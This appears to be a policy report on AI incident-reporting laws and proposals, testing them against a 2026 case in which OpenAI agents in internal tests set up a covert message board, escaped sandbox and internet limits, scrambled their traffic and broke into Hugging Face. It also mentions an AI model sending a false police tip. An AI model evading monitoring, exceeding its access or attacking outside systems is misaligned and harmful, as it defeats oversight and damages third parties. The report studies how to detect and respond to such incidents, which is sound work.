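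The practices define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The practices also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. A developer following this advice would produce a far more useful record than the states' short statements.

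Voluntary federal guidance can become binding through state law. California's law allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of state law. New York has a similar provision but also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each report. Under the Illinois bill, the federal standard must also require independent audits. It is uncertain whether the October practices would qualify in any of the three states, since the state laws set fixed deadlines and the practices are voluntary.

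*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that, as of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report after an AI system broke out of its limits.

### How many reports the authorities have

Nobody outside the authorities appears to know how many incident reports they have received. California accepts reports from developers and the public through an online portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the portal but doesn't give a count, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Snow's statement indicates that the state did not regard the Hugging Face attack as reportable, but it doesn't show whether developers have reported anything else.

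The first official figures may come soon. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029.

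Anonymised reports will be hard to write if there are only a few incidents. Suppose California had reviewed three, all at well-known companies. Almost any detail about the model or the damage could identify the company, but a summary without them would give other developers little to look for in their own records. A report of zero could mean that no critical safety incidents had occurred, that companies had judged those that did to fall below the threshold, or that nobody had noticed them.

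Two filings are publicly known in Europe: OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face and its report about the wiki. There may be others, since the Commission does not appear to have published a total. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that on 16 November the AI Office updated the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement activities and presented a review of technological developments, including incidents. This suggests that the office is comparing at least some events, though the review may rely partly on public information.

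*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November and written with a group led by Scott Singer, considers what California should do with the information it collects. It calls SB 53 a critical first step and describes the law as a way to gather evidence, which relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose what they know, and gives public bodies some means of checking. This approach suits a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules, but it depends on the evidence reaching the state.

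The group therefore concludes that California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that can evaluate models independently. It also expects the state's early decisions about how to sort incident reports to shape how it manages AI risks for years to come. These are recommendations for carrying out the law. The group did not measure how well the law has worked, which would be difficult before the state has published any reports. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the outcome, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at the California office that receives the reports.

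## Proposed reporting systems tested against past failures

The laws in force probably did not require OpenAI to report anything its staff saw in May and June 2026. Researchers and a former official have proposed changes that might have led to an earlier warning. Some would widen the duty to report, and others would appoint someone to investigate incidents or decide how to respond.

### Who would report, and what

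In September 2026 the think tank GovAI recommended seven changes to the reporting laws of the EU and the American states:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Have independent investigators examine the more serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require better ways of establishing which agent caused an event.
5. Specify which data developers have to keep.
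6. Try out safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

OpenAI's agents set up their first message board during training, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. A law would have required a report in May only if it covered both near misses and internal work. Marking every agent's traffic to identify its developer might have helped later, because Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it found the intruder. But these agents scrambled their traffic and worked through other people's machines, so a mark that an agent could remove might have been missing.

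*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes gathering reports from more kinds of people through three channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, organisations and individuals could voluntarily report others, and journalists, watchdogs and the public could report what they came across. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does for transport.

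Dixon and Frase drew on the experience of other industries, including healthcare, which relied on voluntary reports that left out incidents and produced data analysts could not compare. The two main public collections of AI incidents had a similar problem because each classified harm in its own way. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023. Under their hybrid proposal, a central authority would set minimum requirements for reports, and individual agencies could adapt them to their own fields.

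In their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang object to laws that single out the makers of very large models. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that could change its strategy as it spread. The developer of such a model would receive no transcripts and have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole deployment supply chain, which could include the companies that host models, build agents from them or use them. They would also judge a system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where it is used, not only by the computing power used to train it.

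The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a more gradual approach for the UK. Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, recommends that the government first report incidents in its own use of AI in public services. It would then ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are, and build a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. This would be easy to start, since a government can order its own departments to report. But the first step might not have covered even the agents that escaped from AISI's test in July, because AISI was testing those models rather than using them to deliver a public service.

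### Who would investigate, judge and act

METR called for independent root-cause investigations soon after the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, companies would log incidents systematically, and outsiders would lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it.

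METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, so a model's own account is not enough. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

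The shortest of the proposed deadlines comes from Apollo Research. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require a developer to write a "national security case", a structured argument that an advanced system does not pose an unacceptable threat, before releasing it. For example, the developer might claim that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without security training carry out a realistic cyberattack, and support the claim with test results. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if it did no harm, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

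The agency could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the system and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega modelled these powers on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. The definition of an incident is clever because staff know in advance which evidence should worry them. But it misses any danger that nobody thought to include in the case, and a developer would have a reason to make its claims vague. The regime also covers only publicly released systems, though Ortega notes that a developer could in principle write a case for internal use too.

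In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a reprint of her essay, Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of technical leaders from the main AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and openly downloadable models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was. Each week they would write a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, what they didn't know, and steps to reduce the risk.

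The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. She points to a group she ran at CISA in which competing companies shared sensitive information about cyber threats, though she admits it had no regular schedule or consequences.

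### How the proposals score on the five steps

In the table, a score of 2 means the proposal gives somebody a specific duty or power that could work before serious harm occurs. A 1 means it helps indirectly, in part, or only after an incident, and a 0 means it adds nothing. The scores are the author's judgement of what each proposal contains and don't measure how well it would work.

| Proposal | Noticing | Sharing | Finding the pattern | Judging | Acting |
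|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven changes to reporting laws | 1: stored data allow later searches, but nobody has to search | 2: near misses and internal incidents become reportable | 1: better attribution makes events easier to match | 1: independent investigations, mostly afterwards | 1: checks on repairs, but no power to stop a run |
| Hybrid reporting | 1: might collect some data automatically | 2: companies, individuals and the public all have a channel | 1: a common standard makes reports comparable | 1: investigations after significant incidents | 1: safety recommendations |
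| Supply-chain reporting | 1: draws on people who see open models and agents in use | 2: reports no longer depend on the developer | 1: common standards | 1: standards for analysing incidents | 0: no new power to intervene |
| UK plan | 0: relies on others to notice | 1: begins with the government's own systems | 2: one department monitors incidents | 1: staff investigate and assess risks | 1: staff respond, but with no stated powers |
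| Root-cause investigations | 1: companies log what they find | 1: outsiders see the evidence from serious incidents | 1: searches one company's training data for similar cases | 1: establishes motives and causes, but slowly | 0: leaves repairs to the company |
| National security regime | 1: states beforehand which evidence matters | 2: notice within 24 hours, but not from internal tests | 1: one agency receives every notice | 2: written claims set the standard in advance | 2: containment and compulsory improvements |
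| Weekly council | 1: an official can order more tests | 1: regular meetings, but no legal duty to speak | 2: members compare signals every week | 2: one official has to reach a decision | 2: the same official can start an emergency response |
| Total out of 14 | 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Sharing is the only step for which most of the proposals score 2. Noticing has the lowest total, because none of the proposals clearly requires a company to read its transcripts or monitor its agents while they run. Anthropic, for example, didn't know about its January 2026 intrusion until August, so even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have produced no report for seven months.

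Combining the seven legal changes with the weekly council would give a 2 for every step except noticing. That gap might be the easiest to close, because a company can install a monitor without waiting for a new law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors could test how much misbehaviour a company notices, as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic.

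Acting has the second-lowest total. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. It warns that a reporting duty without enforcement gets incidents recorded faster but doesn't prevent them. Regulators also need the expertise to understand reports and the legal authority to act on them.

Congress is considering three proposals that, according to Hashim and colleagues, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. But this requirement would not have prevented the July intrusion, which began in an internal test.

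Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, puts more weight on prevention, arguing that the recent incidents came from faulty test environments and that cybersecurity standards from several years ago could have prevented them. This is persuasive for the misconfigured environment at Irregular, but less so for OpenAI, whose agents found previously unknown flaws in its package service. Thallam also suggests that Congress could set up incident reporting. Reporting would help with prevention, since a report about one faulty environment can lead other companies to fix theirs.

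### The Hugging Face timeline under different rules

Running the proposals through the events of 2026 gives a more concrete test. The answers are the author's own reasoning, and they rest on these assumptions:

- Each proposal was already in force in January 2026, and its recipient had enough staff to read reports on the day they arrived.
- OpenAI "knew" something as soon as any team knew it, and it reported everything that team knew.
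- A near miss includes agents getting round the limits on their communication or internet access, even if they harm nobody.
- The recipient held only public information and whatever other organisations would have reported by then under the same rules.

| Date in 2026 | Due under the laws in force? | Due under the proposals? | Who would have received it? | Anything to match it with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
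| 26 May: an OpenAI team sees the message board and forbidden internet access | Probably not | Yes, under the seven legal changes | The EU's AI Office and the California office | Similar escapes at other developers, but nothing about Hugging Face |
| 27 June: on-call staff trace an alert to agents using the board | Probably not | Yes, under the same changes | The same offices | OpenAI's own report from May |
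| 5 July: responders find a serious compromise of the package service | Not in California; doubtful in the EU | Yes, under the same changes | The same offices | OpenAI's reports from May and June |
| 16 July: Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown AI system | Not under the AI laws; possibly under cybersecurity or data laws | Possibly, if reporting extended to the supply chain | In fact, law enforcement; under the proposals, an incident body | All three OpenAI reports, if the same body held them |
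| 20 July: the companies connect their investigations | Disputed in the EU, where OpenAI did notify the authorities; not in California, according to officials | Yes, under the seven legal changes | The AI Office and the California office | Hugging Face's report, but the companies had already made the match |

The first report would probably not have revealed much on its own. METR had described 44 incidents a week earlier, including escapes from sandboxes, so an official might have concluded that OpenAI had a common problem. The report of 27 June would have been more useful because it described the same kind of message board a month later. The official could have asked whether the staff handling the alert knew about the May observation. An outside office might thus have combined evidence that two groups inside OpenAI had not put together themselves.

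By 5 July the recipient would have had three reports and a good reason to ask OpenAI not to restart its tests, but the seven changes include no power to forbid a restart. Ortega's regime includes emergency containment, but it would not have applied because the agents were in an internal test. A regulator would have needed both the wider reporting duty in the seven changes and the emergency powers in Ortega's regime.

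The value of each report would also have depended on the deadline:

| What OpenAI knew | Report due in 24 hours | Report due in 72 hours | Report due in 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Hugging Face's server first gave confidential data to an agent on 11 July. Under California's usual 15-day deadline, a report on the June alert could have arrived a day too late, and a report on the 5 July compromise could have arrived as late as the day the companies found the link. A 72-hour deadline would have left 11 days to prevent the intrusion after a report on the June alert. Only a 24-hour deadline would have guaranteed a report on the July compromise before OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. If the EU had treated the compromise as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code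 of Practice would have allowed five days, until 10 July.

Companies often want to finish investigating before they report. Fischer and Presta describe another case, in which OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company waited a month to tell the government, then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short first notice to a named recipient, with a fuller report later, would deal with both problems.

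Easterly's council could have worked without a new reporting law. It would have met at least six times between 26 May and 11 July, including at least once between the June alert and the restart on 7 July. But OpenAI's representative could have mentioned the message board only if colleagues had passed the news up, and that news had not reached even the leaders who handled the compromise of 5 July.

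The other proposals would have contributed little before the intrusion. A public reporting channel would not have helped the wiki's moderator, who took the posts for spam. The UK plan would have imposed its first duties on British public services. A root-cause investigation that started after 5 July would have had only six days before the intrusion.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would have been much easier to interpret if the same body had already held OpenAI's reports. An official could have asked every developer with a recent escape to compare its records with Hugging Face's. Since Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, the companies might have made the link by 17 July instead of 20 July. But if Hugging Face had reported to the police or a cybersecurity agency and OpenAI to an AI regulator, somebody would still have had to combine the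 reports.

The assumption that OpenAI would have reported everything is generous. Suppose that on each of the three dates up to 5 July there was a 30% chance that staff would recognise a reportable event and tell the company's lawyers. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one report would have been about 66% (1 − 0.7³). But the same habits probably affected all three decisions, so the probability could be closer to 30%.

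The seven changes also benefit from hindsight, because GovAI proposed them after the intrusion and discussed it as an example. A fairer test would be an incident that was unknown when GovAI wrote the list, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which became public in October. Hoefer notes that an Anthropic model sent the tip in July but that the company didn't detect it until late September. The changes would have made the incident clearly reportable, but no report would have been due before the company detected it.

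### Whether near misses would flood the recipient

A duty to report every near miss could make the important reports hard to find. Staff at an office that received thousands of reports a day would become less attentive, as people who handle constant false alarms do. If six developers each found 8,000 cases of cheating a day and one official could assess 40 a day, assessing them all would take 1,200 officials.

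The experts at The Future Society's meeting discussed a compromise in which companies would have to report severe incidents but could choose whether to report near misses and early warning signs. This would limit the number of reports, but OpenAI would not have had to report anything in May and June.

It might work better to define urgent near misses by behaviour. A rule could require companies to report within 24 hours if an agent left its sandbox, disabled a monitor or secretly contacted agents it was supposed to be isolated from. If such cases made up one in 1,000 of those above, two officials could assess them all. Developers could report ordinary cheating as monthly totals, so a sudden rise would still be visible. This system would probably have covered all three OpenAI observations, but the list would again be partly based on hindsight and might omit a new kind of misbehaviour.

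The list would also need regular revision. A rule requiring companies to report any "unexpected internet access", for instance, would not have covered the visa applications, because the model had permission to use the internet. A short optional category for strange behaviour that fits no other category would help, as long as someone read the reports filed under it.

### Protecting those who report

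Hoefer points out that a candid incident report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to people trying to prevent another incident. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest legal safe harbours for companies that take part in a reporting scheme. But a negligent company could then escape the consequences of its carelessness by reporting it.

Aviation has half a century of experience with piecing together scattered warnings. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the controller's clearance. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United had a confidential reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

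The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, and NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes or hazards. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details before they remove the names. If a hazard looks urgent, they can alert the FAA and others without revealing who reported it.

The legal protection for confidential reports is limited. The FAA waives a fine or suspension only if the person sent a report to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the person has not broken the rules in the previous five years. The FAA can still record a violation that it discovers by other means.

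Under a similar rule for AI companies, OpenAI could have reported the May message board by 5 June and avoided a penalty for it. The rule would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was closer to an accident than a near miss. It might not have covered the decision to resume testing on 7 July either, because the company had been warned by then and the risk was no longer inadvertent in the same way. A narrow safe harbour can encourage early reports without excusing what a company does after it recognises a danger.

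Protection works better when there is a good chance that somebody else will discover the incident. Let r be the cost to a company of reporting, q the chance that the incident comes out anyway and F the cost if it comes out after the company has hidden it. Reporting is in the company's interest if

r < q × F

Suppose that F is 100, reporting costs 20 and the chance of discovery is 5%. The company saves money by keeping quiet, since the expected cost of silence is only 5. A safe harbour that halves the cost of reporting to 10 doesn't change this. Raising the chance of discovery to 15% also isn't enough if reporting still costs 20. Together, the two changes make reporting worthwhile, because 10 is less than 15. (These figures are invented.)

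Controllers and radar can often detect a pilot's mistake, which gives the pilot a good reason to report it first, but a developer may have less reason to report an agent's misbehaviour because it may be the only one with the transcript. Outside evaluators, better attribution and protection for employees who speak up would all raise q and so make a safe harbour more effective. As another incentive, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and gradually get it back by taking part in good faith.

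American policy has moved between threats and protection. The White House task force warned in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but its statement demanding reports specified no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent, says that in November the task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. If so, the advice would give companies some reassurance but would not protect them from private lawsuits or state prosecutors.

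A safe harbour also does little for a company that already faces little liability. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break into other systems, partly because the main American hacking law requires intentional unauthorised access. If they are right, companies may fear bad publicity more than punishment, and legal protection would not prevent bad publicity. Congress could make the safe harbour more valuable by increasing liability for incidents that companies hide and reducing it for those they report promptly.

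Other features of aviation's reporting system are harder to copy. NASA can conceal a pilot's identity among hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a report that an unreleased research model had escaped could come from only a few companies. The aviation system also protects individuals, whereas most AI proposals protect the company. An on-call employee at OpenAI might have been more willing to report directly to a neutral body than to persuade the company to report, though a rule would have to bar the employee from revealing secrets unrelated to the danger.

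Two million reports show that people will use a scheme they trust, but that number alone doesn't establish that the scheme prevents accidents. Aviation has become safer for many other reasons too.

### One body or several, and how much to publish

A central body can compare reports from companies that don't talk to each other, but if its staff dismiss a pattern, everyone who relies on them may miss it. This was one of Richard Posner's objections to centralising American intelligence. Easterly's proposal goes further and leaves the decision to one official. That official would clearly be accountable, but a warning might be ignored if they were distracted or committed to another policy.

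Several groups could examine the same reports. If two groups worked independently and each had a 60% chance of recognising a danger, the chance that at least one recognised it would be 84% (1 − 0.4²). The benefit disappears if the second group accepts the first one's assessment. Easterly's requirement to record evidence for and against each scenario would help a little, since somebody outside the council with access to the assessment could challenge it.

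Dixon and Frase's proposal would also avoid depending on one body, by having several agencies follow common minimum standards. A health agency could recognise problems with medical AI that a cybersecurity agency would miss, and common standards would let each search the other's reports. But the agencies would need a duty to exchange reports, or they could fail to share important information, as the CIA and FBI did before September 2001. Every additional copy of the reports would make it easier for an attacker to steal a list of weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed.

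Secrecy reduces that risk but can prevent other companies from learning. Easterly's weekly assessments would be classified. The companies on the council might hear enough to check their own models, but a small firm like Irregular or a website like the German wiki would probably not be a member. According to The Future Society's summary, confidentiality clauses in contracts also typically stop developers and the businesses using their models from seeing each other's data, so neither can establish where a fault began.

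If OpenAI had told only a confidential office about the July intrusion, Anthropic might not have searched its own transcripts until months later, unless the office had quickly passed on a warning. The EU's rules don't routinely require that.

A two-part report could address much of this objection. The confidential part would contain transcripts, unfixed vulnerabilities and details of the model. The public part, published within a few days, would cover what had happened and what others should check. For the July intrusion, it could have included the fact that agents in a developer's internal hacking test had reached the internet through a package service and attacked outside companies. Other developers could then have started searching without knowing how to reproduce the attack.

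Removing too much detail would make such a notice useless. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July did not prompt a search at Anthropic, perhaps because Hugging Face could not say that the intruder came from a developer's test. A confidential scheme could publish that fact without naming the developer, but so few companies run tests on this scale that journalists would probably work out the name.
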